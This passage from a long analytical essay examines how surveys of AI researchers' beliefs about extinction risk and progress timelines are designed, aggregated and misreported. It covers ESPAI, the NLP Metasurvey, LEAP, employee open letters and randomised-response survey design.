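Sponsors might also influence the people who write the questions. Grace doubts this happened, because money for such surveys has been easy to find and much of it goes to the respondents. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that survey designers try to please funders, but it doesn't address the possibility that the two groups already share a view of which questions matter.

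### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A researcher who fears looking foolish has to judge what her colleagues think, and she may get it wrong. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. This is the survey in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The team asked 480 people for their own opinions on disputed questions and for predictions of how others in the survey would answer.

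Some predictions were far off. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines. People may have been judging opinion by the colleagues who talk most, or by the companies spending the most on scale.

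The team estimated that its survey reached about 5% of active researchers in the field. If believers in scaling were less likely to take part, the predictions may have been closer to the views of the whole field than to those of the sample. The most striking errors also concerned research methods, so they don't show that researchers misjudge one another's views on extinction.

Still, the same mistake could easily happen with AI risk. Suppose that 40% of a department privately worries about catastrophe, but everyone believes the figure is 10%. Those who worry keep quiet to avoid seeming odd, and their colleagues take the silence as proof that hardly anyone is worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It would distort interviews and conversations at work more than anonymous surveys. Personal impressions of the field, which both sides used in the argument over ESPAI's response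 rate, would also be less trustworthy than they seem. AI Impacts could test for it by asking respondents to predict the median answer to its extinction question.

### Speaking as an employee

Employees who speak openly about risk may face retaliation as well as embarrassment. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to allow open criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against people who shared risk-related information publicly after other channels had failed. They probably would not have written the letter if they had felt safe saying what they thought.

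Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation thread, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

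If he is right, public statements and on-the-record interviews understate how worried these people are. He could hear conversations that no survey team could. But he named nobody and gave no numbers, so "many" could mean five people or a hundred. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and a person who has just resigned to warn people may remember the frightened conversations better than the calm ones.

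His finances give some reason to take him seriously. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by making the company's technology sound powerful. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Two senior colleagues supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

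Both men confirmed that people at the company are afraid, but they didn't describe executives softening their words. They are counterexamples to Coxon's claim, since they have senior jobs and spoke bluntly in public. They may always have been willing to speak this way, or Coxon may have made it easier by going first. Both also work on safety, and people who choose that work are likely to be more worried than a typical engineer. A survey could easily test Marks's remark about seniority, and ESPAI found no such trend among published authors.

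Axios also reports the opposite suspicion, that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and encourage rules that would protect them from competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. An employee might tone down her fears to sound sensible or play them up to make the product sound powerful, and she might do both with different audiences. We therefore can't work out what employees think by assuming that they always understate their fears in public.

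### Open letters

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By September, it had more than 1,300.

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, although readers could easily mistake it for a call to stop. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how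 likely the signer thinks extinction is.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. The list had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, but also recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so these figures are not counts of AI researchers.

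More than a thousand employees were willing to support the letter's request, which counters the claim that only outsiders care. The letter can't show what share of employees agree, because nobody reported how many people saw it and decided not to sign, or whether they disagreed with it, were too busy or were afraid. Anthropic's large number of signatures might mean that its staff are more worried than Google's, or that more of them heard about the letter from a colleague.

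Signing was also unusually safe. As the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An employee whose chief executive has signed may even feel some pressure to sign too. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, stayed anonymous. That is a large share for a cause their bosses supported, though some may dislike publicity.

Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on the military use of AI. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The signers' employers were reportedly negotiating for the kind of military contract that worried them. People may hide their names more often when they oppose their employer. But the letters also differed in subject, and most signers of the military letter came from Google.

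Letters can also change what people believe their colleagues think. The employees who wrote about military AI argued that the government's pressure on companies worked only "if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their stated aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity". This directly counters pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge their peers' views, but later signatures aren't independent evidence of opinion because each signatory could see how many had signed before.

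### An anonymous survey inside the companies

An anonymous survey of company staff could supply what resignations and letters lack, especially answers from people who aren't worried. It could use ESPAI's extinction question word for word, so that its results could be compared with published authors' answers. If it also recorded seniority and type of work, researchers could test Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned. Both would have to be recorded in broad groups to keep the answers anonymous, because anyone at the company could identify the only head of an interpretability team.

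Employees might not trust a promise of anonymity, especially if they open the survey on a company laptop. Survey researchers have a method called randomised response that protects people even if their employer obtains every answer. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Do you think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction?" Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth. Nobody can tell from a "yes" what an individual believes, but the team can work out the share for the whole group. If *y* is the share who say yes and *p* is the share who believe it, then:

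*y* = ½ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*y* − 1

If 350 of 500 employees say yes, *y* is 70% and the true share is about 40%. This estimate is less precise than one from direct questions, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with four if the same 500 people had answered directly and honestly. Some people also distrust the coin or ignore the instructions.

To test Coxon's claim, the team could tell a random half of the staff that management will see their department's average answer, and the other half that only outside researchers will see any results. If senior people in the first group gave much lower estimates than those in the second, that would be good evidence that the audience affects what they say. Comparing people's survey answers with their published interviews would be closer to what Coxon described, but the team would need to know who the respondents were, so it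 would have to promise confidentiality instead of anonymity.

An outside organisation would have to run the survey, since few employees would admit doubts about their company to its human resources department. The organisation would still need the company's cooperation to reach everyone. With it, the organisation would have a complete list of the people it wanted to study, which no survey of the wider field has had.

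## How answers become headlines and trends

Suppose ten researchers put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. A journalist reporting only one number could choose from at least three. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by the number of researchers, is 10.3%. The share who answered 10% or more is 40%.

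Each figure measures something different. The median is the middle researcher's estimate. The mean gives every researcher's estimate equal weight, which makes it more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. The share is the percentage of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more, a threshold that somebody has to choose. The share would be 60% with a threshold of 5%, and 20% with a threshold of 20%.

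Changing a few answers also affects each figure differently. If the most worried person said 100% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 15.3%, while the median and the share would stay the same. If the two people who said 10% had said 9%, the share would fall from 40% to 20%, while the mean would fall only slightly and the median would stay the same.

### The spread behind the 5%

In ESPAI 2023, 2,704 people divided 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts of machines that outperform humans at every task. About 42% gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, 20% gave them at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave them 10% or more. Reported alone, the median of 5% could wrongly suggest that most researchers agree on roughly that figure.

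AI Impacts gives the mean and median for all five outcomes:

| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% because each respondent's answers did. The medians add up to only 75%, so together they can't be a typical researcher's forecast.

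All five medians are multiples of five, as we would expect if most people answered in round numbers. The raw answers about dates show the same pattern. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists nine percentiles of the number of years people gave for the automation of every occupation, and all nine are multiples of five, from 10, 20 and 35 up to 200 and 500. When so many people choose the same few numbers, a median can stay at 5% even if many respondents become more or less worried.

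Medians can be even more misleading when people choose from categories. AI Impacts asked 299 respondents how likely it was that a particular argument was right. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even", but only 24% chose it, while 47% thought the argument was unlikely to be right and 29% thought it was likely.

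### What the reanalysis changed

Dates need more processing than probabilities. Each person gives AI Impacts three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's points, then averages the curves. It can't average the years directly because a few people give enormous numbers. Among those asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

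In December 2024, Tom Adamczewski published a reanalysis of these steps on the AI Impacts website. He looked only at forecasts of dates, so his results don't affect the 5% figure for extinction. He found that the type of curve AI Impacts used can match two of a person's points exactly but not always the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That is a large error for one person, but the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points.

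Two other choices mattered much more. He took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, giving each equal weight. (His figure for occupations under the old method is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
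| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast looks more certain than either of its parts. Its probability rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks and almost 800 for occupations. Pooling two groups who disagree by decades should, if anything, have made the forecast less certain. The range narrows because the forecast uses the median, which is unaffected by how far away the dissenting answers are. For the years around 2080 to 2100, many people thought full automation of occupations was almost impossible, and many others thought it was almost certain. A mean falls between the two camps, whereas a median moves quickly from one to the other once the majority changes sides.

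Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He is much more confident about another change, shading the chart to show the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The shaded band in the original charts showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band covering 95% of individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart.

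Whether to combine the answers about tasks and occupations is debatable. If both questions are about the same event, pooling them is no stranger than pooling the two answer formats, as Grace and colleagues already do. But neither group gave a date near 2073. Adamczewski favors combining them because he thinks people will repeat one number whatever the researchers do, and will pick the one they like if there are two. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. VentureBeat also used the tasks result in its headline, reporting an even chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. The preprint's abstract included both dates, so publishing them side by side was clearly not enough to get both reported.

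### Misreading a median and a vote share

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. At least one news report on ESPAI misreported this as 5% of researchers expecting extinction. In the invented group of ten, the median is 5%, but nobody thinks extinction is more likely than not. The mistake makes a modest worry shared by many researchers look like a firm belief held by a few. Scientific American reported the median correctly in an article that was otherwise very critical of the survey.

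The mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, so at most about 32% of respondents could have given extinction or something similar a probability of 50% or higher. If more had, their answers alone would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. This limit assumes that everyone else answered zero, so the real share is probably much lower.

Survey teams also make mistakes. AI Impacts asked whether users in 2028 will be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Its results page lists 5% of respondents as thinking this very unlikely, but the percentages for that question add up to only 80%. In the paper, Grace and colleagues report 26% instead of 5%.

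The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake that was harder to spot when it announced results from LEAP, its standing panel, in November 2025. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing cancer cures by itself. But it had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely that scenario was.

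Bouchard explained the difference with an election. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote does not think he has a 55% chance of winning, and may well put his chance at 80% or 90%. The same applies to the panel. Let *P* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it if it did not. Then:

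expected share = *aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)

If all panellists would agree on what had happened, *a* is 100%, *b* is zero, and the expected share equals the probability. Otherwise, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of only 4% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, but 28% if *a* is 70% and *b* is 5%. Disagreement is quite likely, since some panellists in 2025 thought the slow scenario had already come true.

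Panellists may have given the most likely result rather than an average. In another of Bouchard's examples, an expert is asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. If she thinks an eruption has a 51% chance, she might sensibly answer 100%, since that is the most likely result.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question by saying that the institute can check predictions about the panel's votes and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask it, but it doesn't make a vote share a probability. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

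### Changes of mind and changes of sample

When two surveys a few years apart give different results, researchers may have changed their minds, or the surveys may have reached different researchers. Suppose 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 4% on average and never change their minds. If 100 newcomers who put it at 10% join the field, the average rises to 7%.

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so its results can shift because researchers changed their minds or because different people answered. Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so at least half of them were not yet in that area in 2016. A panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people again, but some of them drop out, and those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject. They also get more practice at forecasting than their colleagues.

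Comparing surveys over time also requires the questions to stay the same. AI Impacts reran the 2016 survey in 2022 with almost identical questions, again surveying authors from the same two conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Baobao Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions for their 2019 survey, so their median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes is poor evidence that worry dipped that year.

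Grace and colleagues compare the first three editions of ESPAI. AI Impacts presents the fourth, from 2024, separately in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| ESPAI result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
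| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months before the next survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its recruitment from two publication venues to six, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Most of the shift therefore probably came from a change in researchers' expectations.

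Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that forecasts for machine abilities as a whole changed so much more than forecasts for specific tasks.

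On the question about extremely bad outcomes, researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, more than four times the standard error, and the mean fell as well. The median stayed at 5% throughout, so it does not show this change.

Answers to the extinction questions don't confirm the fall. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general version and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the version about loss of control. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so the margin of error on each change is roughly four points, and worry could have fallen or risen a little.

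The forecast arrival date for the machines moved 13 years earlier, but respondents' answers about the outcome did not become more pessimistic. These results are compatible because the five-outcome question told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point. A researcher who moves her forecast from 2060 to 2047 has no obvious reason to change her answer, unless she thinks people will have too little time to prepare.

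The clearest changes since 2016 are in other rows of the table and would not appear in a headline about extinction risk. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely good outcome halved by 2022, and the share who want safety research prioritized more rose by 19 percentage points.

### LEAP in 2026

LEAP's expert panel is broader than ESPAI's sample because it includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and company leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Each wave of questions has its own theme, and recent waves have covered robotics, the economy and AI timelines. The panel's answers can therefore show a change of mind only where the institute repeats a question.

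The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, was about catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a disaster in which more than 10% of all people die within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one this large could happen.

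These figures can't extend ESPAI's series because they measure a different outcome. They count a disaster that kills one person in ten, which is far short of extinction, and they leave out a future in which everybody survives under the control of machines. Each figure also depends on a scenario, so getting one overall probability would require weighting each scenario by how likely it is. The 23% for rapid progress can't serve as that weight, since it is a predicted vote share, not the probability of that scenario.

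The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%, so experts don't consider every AI risk less likely than the public does. Most forecasters who expected such an event had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

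The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for each person before taking the median. This is the right order because the ratio of two medians may not match anyone's view.

### Faster or slower

Views on the pace of AI development show how much a headline can depend on which answers a writer adds together. AI Impacts asked 675 people in 2023 what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of these, 26.9% chose the current speed. Another 38.4% chose a faster pace (15.6% wanted it much faster and 22.8% somewhat faster), and 34.7% chose a slower one (29.9% wanted it somewhat slower and 4.8% much slower).

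One newspaper could correctly report that 65% of AI researchers do not want AI to slow down, and another that 62% do not want it to speed up. More researchers chose a faster pace than a slower one, but the 3.7-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

Respondents were also asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that competitors would carry on. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" may therefore oppose a slowdown only in her own country or company. The question is also about what would make people hopeful, and a person can hope for slower progress without thinking that governments should or could enforce it.

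The UCL team asked a different question in 2024. According to Tech Brew, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. It would be wrong to report the first group as supporters of a slowdown, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position, and a researcher who is happy with the current speed would also have reason to reject it. In ESPAI, too, only 15.6% chose the fastest option.

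Neither team asked whether companies should stop or pause work on the most advanced systems. Both teams also ran their surveys at least about two years before company employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, so the surveys are weak evidence of what researchers want now.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about particular tasks can be checked much sooner than forecasts about extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift.

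Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or produce publishable theorems. That implies they gave AI an even chance of doing such mathematics by the mid-2040s at the earliest.

In 2024 there was an early sign that AI might progress faster in mathematics. In April, the AI Index report still listed competition-level mathematics among the areas where AI trailed people. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medal did not meet either of the survey's milestones, because contest problems already have known solutions.

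A shorter-range forecast from LEAP has already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked. The institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests.

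Researchers have also sometimes moved their forecasts later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later dates in 2023, which suggests that the earlier respondents expected some of them too soon. It is harder to show that a forecast was too early than that it was too late. A single proof is enough to show that AI can solve an old mathematical problem. But if no robot has wired a house by the forecast date, the forecast could still have been right, because a well-funded laboratory might have been able to build one within a year and seen no reason to try.

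A survey can also report experts' beliefs accurately when their forecasts are wrong. An expert who predicted in the LEAP survey that AI would solve 14% of the hard programming problems by the end of 2026 was wrong, but the survey still recorded her belief correctly. If only the panellists who expected the fastest progress had answered, the survey's forecast would probably have been closer to the truth, but it would have given a worse picture of what experts believed.
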